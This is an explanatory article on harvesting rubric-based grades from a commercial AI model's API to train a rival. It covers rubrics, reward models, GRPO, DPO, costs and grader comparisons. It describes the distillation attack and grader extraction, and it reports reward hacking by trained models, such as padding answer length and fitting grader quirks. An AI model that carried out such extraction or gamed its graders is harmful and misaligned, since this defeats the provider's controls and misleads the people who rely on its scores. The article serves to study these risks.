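# Harvesting rubric-based grades from an AI model to train a rival

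## Rubrics, graders and rewards

Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, accused its Chinese competitor DeepSeek in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of having Claude grade answers against written criteria. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was using Claude as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The accusation raises the questions of what a competitor can build from another company's grades, and whether that company can prevent it while still selling a model that grades.

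Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It is common and legitimate, as Anthropic notes, and developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The outputs are mostly answers, and the weaker model is trained to give similar answers to the same questions. A grade is also an output, but an unusual one, because it judges an answer that another model may have written. In grade harvesting, a developer collects grades in bulk from another company's model (the provider's) and uses them to train a competing model (the rival).

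A rival can collect grades without a copy of the provider's model, because providers sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive text back. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well an outsider can copy a grader, describes a strict "black-box" setting in which the outsider sees only the model's replies. The outsider has no access to the training data, the architecture, the parameters (the numbers that training has set inside the model) or the logits (the raw scores from which the model picks its next word). The rival therefore has to learn how the provider's model tells good answers from bad ones from those replies alone.

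### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a language-model rubric: its criteria are written in plain language, an explicit structure connects them, each is a unit independent of the others, and different evaluators can check each one and reach the same result. Rubrics also vary in how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric uses statements that are each either true or false of the answer.

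Atomic criteria can be very specific. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt (the text a user sends to a model) asking how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. One criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Its weight, which determines how much it counts, is nine points. People wrote the rubrics for that study, with an average of 10.4 criteria for each general prompt and 18.0 for each expert prompt in science or mathematics.

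To train a model on such verdicts, a developer has to reduce them to one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, do it by division:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all weights)

or, in symbols,

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and wⱼ is the weight of criterion j. The value of cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight puts scores for all prompts on the same scale from 0 to 1, whether a rubric has seven criteria or twenty.

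Suppose that someone who takes warfarin, a drug against blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. A short rubric for this question, applied to three answers, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the bleeding risk | 5 | met | met | not met |
| Sends the reader to a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | met | not met | met |
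| Names an alternative with its limits | 2 | not met | not met | not met |
| **Score** | 10 | **0.8** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

Answer A earns (5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.8. Another answer, D, sends the reader to a doctor and names paracetamol with its limits, but never mentions bleeding. It scores 0.5, the same as B, although the two answers meet none of the same criteria. Someone who receives only the total can't tell B and D apart without the verdict on each criterion.

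Many rubrics also carry penalties. If the example had another criterion, "recommends a dose of ibuprofen anyway", with a weight of −4, the weights would sum to 6. Under the formula above, an answer that met all three good criteria and avoided the bad one would then score 10 ÷ 6, which is more than 1. Rezaei and colleagues divide by the positive weights alone, so the best possible score stays at 1. OpenAI's HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with a rubric for each, follows the same rule. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes criteria worth between −10 and +10 points and a final score clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Under this rule, answer A would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 if it also recommended a dose, and an answer that only recommended a dose would score −0.4, clipped to 0. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the problem by phrasing their "pitfall" criteria positively ("The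 response avoids misinformation"), so that an answer earns points for avoiding the mistake.

The exact weights may matter less than one would expect. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench. It scored 0.372 with weighted rubrics, 0.376 with the weights left out, and 0.290 with a single generic rubric for every prompt. At least in this experiment, most of the benefit came from criteria specific to each question.

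Gunjal and colleagues distinguish two ways to turn a rubric into a single score. In explicit aggregation, the grading model judges each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the model receives the whole rubric, including the weights, and returns one overall score, in their case from 1 to 10. When they used these scores for training, implicit aggregation did better on the medical test, 0.319 against 0.298 with the same source of rubrics. They attribute this to the grading model's ability to balance the criteria differently from prompt to prompt. The difference is small and comes from one small grading model, so it does little to settle which method is better. For a rival, implicit aggregation captures the provider's model's judgment about how to weigh the criteria, whereas explicit aggregation captures only its yes-or-no verdicts and leaves the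 weighing to the rival's own rubric.

### Prompted graders and trained reward models

A grader is a language model instructed to score answers. Papers also call it a "judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It needs no special training. The prompt contains the question, one or more answers, the criteria and perhaps a reference answer, and the model replies with a grade. It may also give a rationale, which is a written explanation of the grade, such as "The answer warns of bleeding but names no alternative."

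Because the prompt supplies the criteria, the same model can grade both medical advice and computer code. Any capable general-purpose model sold through an API is therefore a potential grader, even if its provider does not market it as one. However, prompted graders are not especially consistent. Sun and colleagues list three things that can change their output even when the quality of the answers stays the same: the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers, and the randomness in how a language model generates text.

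A reward model also turns a question and an answer into a number, but a developer has to train it to do so. Developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which produces the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model learns its standards from a large set of examples, each showing which of two answers somebody preferred, without being given a list of criteria. It usually offers no rationale for its scores. A developer can change a prompted grader's standards by editing a sentence in the prompt, but changing a reward model's standards requires collecting new examples and training again.

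Each training example consists of a question q, a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻. If R(q, a) is the number that the model assigns to an answer, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all examples:

loss = −log σ( R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻) )

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Applied to the gap between the two rewards, it gives the probability that a labeller would prefer a⁺, assuming choices follow the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the probability is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points below the rejected one, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training raises the reward of preferred answers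 and lowers that of rejected ones, and the correction is strongest where the model had the order wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change it. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the company's InstructGPT models, set the zero point by convention, shifting all rewards so that answers written by its human labellers had an average reward of 0.

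In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model towards the answers with higher rewards. The number can come from either a prompted grader or a reward model. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rubric score, without modification, both to pick the better of two answers in an evaluation and as the reward in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to one prompt. The score itself does not show which use it was meant for.

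### Scores, comparisons and rankings

Graders work in three formats. In pointwise grading the model scores a single answer, in pairwise grading it chooses the better of two (sometimes with ties allowed), and in listwise grading it ranks several answers from best to worst.

Scores can be converted into the other formats without another request to the grader. In the warfarin table, the scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 show that A beats B and both beat C, which gives the ranking A, B, C. Sixteen answers need only sixteen scores, whereas comparing every pair directly would take 120 comparisons. Pairwise verdicts can also be combined into a ranking, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) mentions voting and tournaments as ways to do this.

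The conversion is imperfect. B and D tie at 0.5, so their scores don't show which one the grader would choose if it saw them side by side. A grader's scores also sometimes disagree with its direct comparisons. Sun and colleagues asked several models for both, and found that comparisons derived from the scores matched the direct ones in 88.7 per cent of cases on average. Agreement was higher for stronger graders.

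Recovering scores from rankings is harder than deriving rankings from scores. The ranking A, B, C fits scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, but it also fits 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.2, 0.1 and 0, in which case none of the three answers would be fit to show a patient. More comparisons help only up to a point. If labellers prefer A to B in 88 cases out of 100, the Bradley–Terry model puts the gap between them at about 2 points of reward, but both answers could still be excellent or both bad. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, state the general result that comparisons identify differences between rewards but not their absolute level. Estimating the size of a difference also depends on some disagreement among the verdicts. If a grader chose A over B every time, its verdicts would reveal the order of the two but little about the distance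 between them.

### From human labels to model grades

OpenAI trained the reward model behind InstructGPT on human rankings. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 training comparisons, and OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts this way. The procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It was slow and expensive, and two contractors looking at the same pair of answers agreed only about 73 per cent of the time.

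In *Constitutional AI* (late 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave part of this work to a model. They wanted an assistant that would decline to do harm without becoming evasive. Earlier systems had typically needed tens of thousands of human labels, and the team replaced those about harm with roughly ten principles in ordinary language, the "constitution". A model saw a harmful prompt with two possible answers and chose the better one according to one of the principles. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. This was the beginning of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic owned both the grader and the model being trained, so it did not need anyone else's permission to use the grades.

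*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from a model with labels from people on three tasks (summarising text, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) and found that the resulting models performed about equally well. It also tested a variant with no separate reward model, in which an off-the-shelf language model supplied the reward directly during training. This did better than first training a reward model on the language model's labels. Anthropic's remark about Claude functioning as a reward model would fit either method, since a rival could use Claude's grades directly as rewards or train its own reward model on them first.

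For a while the fastest progress came from tasks that needed no grader of this kind. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compare the final answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. Rezaei and colleagues credit R1-Zero with turning attention towards reinforcement learning. This DeepSeek model learned to reason from such checkable rewards, without the usual earlier stage of training on example answers. But no program can check a legal memorandum or a reply to a worried patient. Reward models trained on preferences can cover these tasks, but Gunjal and colleagues object that they need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length or formatting.

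Rubrics offered a middle option between the two. A language model can usually decide whether an answer mentions the bleeding risk, even when no program can decide whether the answer is good. Gunjal and colleagues show that the checkable case is a rubric with one criterion, "matches the known solution", and a weight of 1, so developers could keep their existing training method and change only the source of the reward. Chen and colleagues date the spread of rubrics as rewards to 2025 and 2026 and connect it with the rise of agents, systems that carry out long tasks in settings with no automatic signal of success.

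Today's rubrics are closely related to the constitution of 2022. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat them as the same kind of object at two levels of generality. A constitution holds criteria that don't depend on the prompt, while a rubric holds criteria for a particular prompt. For example, "avoid harm" belongs in a constitution, and "states the bleeding risk" belongs in a rubric for a question about warfarin. In their notation, a constitution is a probability distribution P(R) over possible criteria, and a rubric comes from the conditional distribution P(R | x), where x is the prompt.

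Writing criteria for each prompt takes a great deal of labour when people do it. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, nearly ten for each. Chen and colleagues call the cost of this approach prohibitive and see it as the reason researchers began using models to write rubrics as well. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. A third OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers from the model being trained, which belonged to the separate Qwen family.

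## How grades train another model

Gunjal and colleagues fed GPT-4o-mini's grades directly into reinforcement learning. A developer can also use grades to pick out good answers for ordinary training, sort answers into better and worse pairs, or train a separate reward model. These uses differ in how long the developer needs the grader, how often they have to call it, and what data they keep.

Suppose the model in training answers the warfarin question four times. Three of its answers are A, B and C from the table above, and the fourth, E, meets all three criteria. The grader scores E at 1.0, A at 0.8, B at 0.5 and C at 0.3.

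### Live reward in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, the grader scores each of them, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually relied on a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which avoids training a critic but requires several graded answers for every prompt.

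Each answer receives an advantage, for which *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques, gives the formula:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) ÷ std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The four warfarin answers have a mean reward of 0.65. The squared distances of their rewards from that mean are 0.1225, 0.0225, 0.0225 and 0.1225, which average 0.0725. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.27.

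| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.56 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.35 | −1.30 |

Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in E and A more likely and every token in B and C less likely, with the strongest changes for E and C. Because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even the sentence in B that correctly states the bleeding risk becomes less likely. The model learns only over many groups that answers with such a sentence tend to score higher.

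Most versions of GRPO also limit how much one update can change the model. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 20 per cent in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. Once a token's probability has changed by that much in the favoured direction, changing it further brings no benefit. They also add a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

The exact advantages depend on details of the calculation. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative training objective, mentions one such detail, the convention for computing the standard deviation. If the developer divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, as statisticians do for a sample, the standard deviation becomes 0.31 and E's advantage falls to 1.13. Bhattarai and colleagues compare each answer with the average of the others, which would raise E's advantage to 1.73. Either choice multiplies all four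 advantages by the same factor, so it changes the size of the training step but not its direction.

A grader that is too strict by 0.2 on every answer produces the same advantages as an accurate one, because subtracting the mean removes the error. GRPO therefore needs a grader that ranks answers to the same prompt correctly, even if its absolute scores are wrong. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Four answers that score 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 receive advantages of about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, almost as large as those in the table. If the differences come from random grading errors, the model learns from those errors. When all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the grades the developer paid for.

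Rubrics make such ties less common. A pass-or-fail verdict allows two scores, while the warfarin rubric allows seven (0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0). Bhattarai and colleagues argue that this partial credit helps most early in training, when few answers are completely right, and that errors on different criteria partly cancel out. If the errors are independent and equally large on each criterion's own scale, adding up the criteria divides the error variance by (Σ wⱼ)² ÷ Σ wⱼ². For the warfarin weights of 5, 3 and 2, that is 100 ÷ 38, or about 2.6. However, a grader that consistently overrates confident answers will make the same kind of mistake on several criteria, and those mistakes do not cancel.

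For this use, the developer needs to store only the answers and their scores until the next update. But the grader has to remain available throughout training, because the model's answers change as it learns and each new batch needs new grades. Grading the warfarin group takes four calls if the grader reads the whole rubric at once, and twelve if it judges each of the three criteria separately. Bhattarai and colleagues used 64 prompts with 32 answers each, so a single training step took 2,048 grading calls. These calls took up most of the running time, even with 32 workers sending them in parallel.

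Live reward also exposes a developer to changes by the provider. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used the token probabilities behind DeepSeek-V3.1's grades in *Judging the Judges*, a comparison of graders for rubric-based training. When the model stopped returning those probabilities, the team had to use a newer DeepSeek model for its follow-up runs.

### Filtering for the best answer

A developer can use grades without reinforcement learning. They have a model write several answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest grade, and fine-tune on it, which means training the model to reproduce that answer token by token. Practitioners call this best-of-n selection or rejection sampling. The developer would keep E from the warfarin group and discard A, B and C. If they instead kept every answer that met a threshold of 0.7, they would keep both E and A.

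The benefit comes from having more chances to get a good answer. Suppose that a model writes a fully satisfactory answer one time in five. If its attempts are independent and the grader recognises a good answer when there is one, the chance that the best of n answers is satisfactory is

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

The chance of getting at least one good answer is 20 per cent with one answer, 59 per cent with four and 97 per cent with sixteen. Going from sixteen answers to 64 would quadruple the number of calls but raise the chance by less than three percentage points. If the model never writes a good answer to some question, filtering won't produce one, so the developer would need a stronger model to write the candidates.

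Filtering also favours answers that the grader overrates. The more candidates there are, the more likely the developer is to keep one that scored highly because of a grading error.

The stored data consists of prompts and chosen answers, and it can leave out the scores. If the developer's own model wrote the answers, the data contains no text from the grader. The developer needs the grader only once, before fine-tuning, and grading the warfarin question takes four calls. The developer can repeat the process with the improved model, but each round needs new answers and new grades.

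### Preference pairs for DPO

Filtering ignores what the grader found wrong with the rejected answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the rejected answers as well. It trains on the same kind of examples as a reward model, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a simple rule for producing such pairs from a rubric: the answer with the higher weighted score wins. The four warfarin scores yield six pairs:

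- E over A, E over B and E over C
- A over B and A over C
- B over C

DPO does not need a separate reward model. It starts from the reward-model loss in the previous section and replaces the reward R(q, a) with a quantity computed from the model in training, namely how much more likely the model has become to give answer a:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(a⁺|q) ÷ π₀(a⁺|q) ) − log( π(a⁻|q) ÷ π₀(a⁻|q) ) ] )

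Here π(a|q) is the probability the model in training gives to answer a, and π₀(a|q) is the probability it gave before training. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and a smaller β lets it move further.

For the pair E over B, with β at 0.1, both ratios are 1 before training, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes E four times as likely as before and B half as likely, the expression in square brackets becomes log 4 − log 0.5, or about 2.08. Multiplying by β gives 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59. Training can reduce the loss by making E more likely, B less likely, or both.

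Turning scores into pairs loses some information. E beats C by 0.7 and A by only 0.2, but standard DPO gives both pairs the same form and weight. A developer could keep only the pairs with a wide gap, because a small grading error is less likely to have reversed them.

Making the pairs takes four calls to the grader if it scores each answer against the whole rubric, or six if it compares every pair directly. As with filtering, the developer needs the grader only before training begins. They can then reuse the stored pairs freely, including for other models.

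### Labels for a reward model

A developer can also train their own reward model on the grades. They store the prompts, answers and grades, then train the reward model either on pairs of answers, with the loss from the previous section, or directly on the scores. The reward model can then take over the grading in reinforcement learning. Anthropic used this method in its 2022 constitutional training, with grades from its own model.

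In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one model's grades to train another grader and so reduce the cost of grading. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether each answer met each criterion, giving 25,008 verdicts on 4,168 answers for one of their two datasets. The team then trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run cheaply, which they left unchanged.

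The classifier recovered judgments that the small model didn't reliably give in its written answers. When the researchers asked Qwen3-1.7B whether science answers met a criterion, its F1 score against GPT-4o's verdicts was 0.443, compared with 0.835 using the classifier. F1 combines missed and false positives, and 1 means perfect agreement. When the classifier supplied the reward for training another model with GRPO, that model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With a prompted 8-billion-parameter grader instead, the score reached 0.594 and grading took 10.7 times as long.

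For this use, the developer needs the provider's grader only while collecting labels. Scoring four warfarin answers still takes four calls, or twelve with separate verdicts, but the reinforcement learning that follows takes none. However, the reward model learns from a fixed set of answers. As the main model improves, it may write answers unlike any in that set, where the reward model's scores are less reliable and easier to exploit. This may be one reason Lee and colleagues got better results from direct rewards than from a reward model trained on the same grader's labels.

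### Calls and costs

Suppose that a developer has 10,000 prompts, each with four answers and a rubric of three criteria, and that a live run goes through the prompts three times:

| Use | What the developer stores | When they need the grader | Calls, whole rubric at once | Calls, one criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live reward | Answers and scores, until each update | Throughout training | 120,000 | 360,000 |
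| Filtering | Prompts and best answers | Once, before fine-tuning | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| DPO | Prompts with preferred and rejected answers | Once, before DPO | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Reward model | Prompts, answers and grades | Once, before training the reward model | 40,000 | 120,000 |

A developer can use the same 40,000 grades for filtering, for DPO and for training a reward model. A live run can also produce a dataset for these methods if the developer logs every answer and score instead of deleting them after each update.

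Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that judging each criterion separately raises the cost far less than it raises the number of calls. One likely reason is that a grader reading the whole rubric still has to write a verdict for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer separate verdicts to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion improves the judgment on others.

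A developer can also skip some of the criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used a technique from educational testing to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. The grader then judged only the most informative criteria for each case. With half the usual number of verdicts, their trained model scored within 0.1 points of one trained with full grading.

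Grading fees are very low in small experiments. Liu and colleagues spent $0.99 on GPT-4o-mini to grade 6,400 answers over a complete run of 100 steps, and the same amount of grading with GPT-4o cost $18.42. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a grading tool by Rao and Callison-Burch, describes a 50-step run that cost about $12 with a Google model as the grader. At Liu and colleagues' prices, the 2,048 gradings in one of Bhattarai and colleagues' steps would cost about 32 cents with GPT-4o-mini and $5.89 with GPT-4o. The real bill would be higher, because Bhattarai and colleagues' grader also had to read a long source passage each time.

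Cheaper graders exist as well. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The ordinary language models they tested cost between 16 and 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. One of the two, Perplexity's Decider, has open weights, so a developer can download it. Given these alternatives, someone who buys grades from a leading provider probably wants the quality of its judgment.

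### Evidence from training runs

Gunjal and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that rubric grades can train a model. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them using rubrics. In the baseline, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

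The best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31 per cent. The paper's first version, from July 2025, reported 28 per cent on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

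| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a good reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric that a model had written without seeing such an answer. Rubrics written with access to a reference answer added about another four points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the grader what a correct answer contains, which a rubric does effectively.

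GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and scored the answers on HealthBench, which gave models trained on its grades an advantage. The baseline models shared some of this advantage, but only the rubric-trained models had been trained to satisfy GPT-4o-mini's reading of a rubric, which is what the test measured. GPQA-Diamond avoids most of this problem because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. GPT-4o was used only when a program could not find the chosen option in the model's reply. The 7 per cent gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but it is better evidence that the model had improved.

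Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with material from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B turned the documents into questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B graded Llama's answers. Both GPT-OSS models have open weights, so the experiment did not depend on a provider's API. The grader could read the passage behind each question, but Llama could not.

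On questions held back from training, the original model earned 26.1 per cent of the available points. A version fine-tuned on example answers from the same documents earned 41.8 per cent, and the version trained with GRPO earned 71.7 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B graded both the training answers and this test, using rubrics from the same source. The result shows that the model learned to score well with this grader on new questions, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it may have learned to exploit the grader's particular weaknesses.

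They also ran four tests that need no grader:

| Test | Original model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.53% | 85.44% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06% | 52.88% |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.22% | 33.93% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 24.24% | 32.32% |

Some of the seemingly large science gains may come from the model following the test's instructions more reliably. Each GPQA question has four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent, and the original model was at that level. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain there is 16 more correct answers. The team did a single training run and gave no margin of error, so a repeat could produce somewhat larger or smaller gains.

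Liu and colleagues tested directly how much the choice of grader matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the medical prompts and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, changing only the grader between runs. The untrained model scored 25.7 per cent on the English part of HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the examiner. The team then had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from an unrelated family, score the same answers from the trained models again:

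| Grader during training | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81% | 33.15% | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89% | 30.80% | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.95% | 29.00% | −1.95 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54% | 28.47% | −5.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 29.64% | 28.45% | −1.19 |

The two models trained with OpenAI's graders lost the most when GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading. A grader that was only stricter should have lowered all the scores by similar amounts, so part of the two models' apparent quality was probably a fit to grading tendencies that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini share. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it does not show how much of the original gain of about eight points remains under GLM-5.3-Flash. Training with GPT-4o-mini also more than doubled the average answer length, from 1,610 to 3,869 characters on a subset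 of the test, which may be a mild form of reward hacking.

On GPQA-Diamond, the gains almost disappeared. Averaged over ten orderings of the answer options, the untrained model scored 37.0 per cent, and the five models trained with a single grader scored between 36.1 and 38.4 per cent. These runs lasted only 100 steps on a small model, so longer training might achieve more. Even so, all three studies found larger gains on tests that, like the training, used a language model to grade answers against rubrics than on most tests with fixed answers.

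A more expensive grader did not produce a better model either. GPT-4o cost nearly nineteen times as much as GPT-4o-mini, but the model trained on its grades scored slightly lower under both examiners than the one trained on GPT-4o-mini's. Gunjal and colleagues found that using a rubric made about as much difference as the choice of grader. Depending on the grader, their trained models scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them. All of these experiments trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with inexpensive graders, so they are weak evidence of how much grades from a leading model could help a large rival.

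Graders can differ widely even when the rubric is explicit. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to state that they should not, but it argued that overriding her refusal could be justified. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave it 1.96. The choice of grader would therefore determine whether a model trained on the grade learned to repeat the mistake or avoid it.

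## What grades give that copied answers do not

The usual way to learn from another company's model is to copy its answers. Grades take more work, because the rival's model has to write the answers before the provider's model can grade them. In return, the rival can get four kinds of data that plain copying does not provide:

| What the rival takes | Example for the warfarin question | What the rival can do with it |
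|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 for answer B | Reward, filter or rank its own answers |
| Rationale | "States the bleeding risk but does not send the reader to a pharmacist" | Revise answer B, or train a grader that explains its scores |
| Rubric | The three criteria and their weights | Grade with any model, or train on the text directly |
| Grading ability | A local model that would also give B 0.5 | Grade new answers without the provider |

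Rationales help because they describe what is wrong with an answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model answer open-ended questions and then revise each answer once using a grader's written feedback. A separate grader scored the revised answers higher in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The experiment involved no training, but a developer could fine-tune on the revised answers. The feedback also depended partly on the rubric, which the grader consulted when choosing what to improve.

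Grading ability is the hardest of the four to extract because the rival has to reconstruct it from many individual grades. JudgeStealer attempts this.

The case for taking grades even when the provider's answers are available rests on three premises:

- The provider's model grades better than any grader the rival has.
- Grades on the rival's own answers correct the errors its model actually makes.
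- Training against a grader can carry a model beyond imitation of the provider's answers.

A rival whose own grader is equally good could correct errors and move beyond imitation without the provider's help, so the value of the provider's grades to a rival depends largely on how much better the provider's grader is.

### Open and closed graders

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares open-weight graders with closed ones on 2,458 cases. In each case, the grader decided whether a research report or the record of a coding agent's work met one criterion, and the researchers compared its verdict with a human label. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so random guessing gives 50.

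| Grader | Access | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open weights | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open weights | 91.5 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| Human annotators | | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best closed grader led the best open one by 2.5 points on research reports and 5.1 on coding records. Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on both. In coding, Kimi K2.6 made roughly one and a half times as many errors as GPT-5.4, so the gap there is larger than it may look.

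Closed graders had a clearer lead in judging agents that operate a computer. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recorded runs from screenshots and the agent's own text. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human verdict 89.7 per cent of the time, and Kimi K2.5, the best general-purpose open model, 85.9 per cent. On 284 especially hard runs, Claude scored 69.7 per cent and the best general-purpose open model 58.5 per cent.

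Most of that last gap comes from the open model's leniency. It accepted 91.9 per cent of the successful hard runs but caught only 43.9 per cent of the failures, and 70 per cent of the hard runs were failures. Its balanced accuracy was 67.9 per cent, close to Claude's 69.7. Leniency is still a serious fault in a training signal, because it rewards an agent for claiming to have finished a task it did not finish.

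The same team also trained an open grader, OS-Shepherd-35B, on about 100,000 examples on which several strong graders agreed. It scored 62.7 per cent on the hard runs. An open grader can therefore make up part of the lead by learning from other graders' verdicts.

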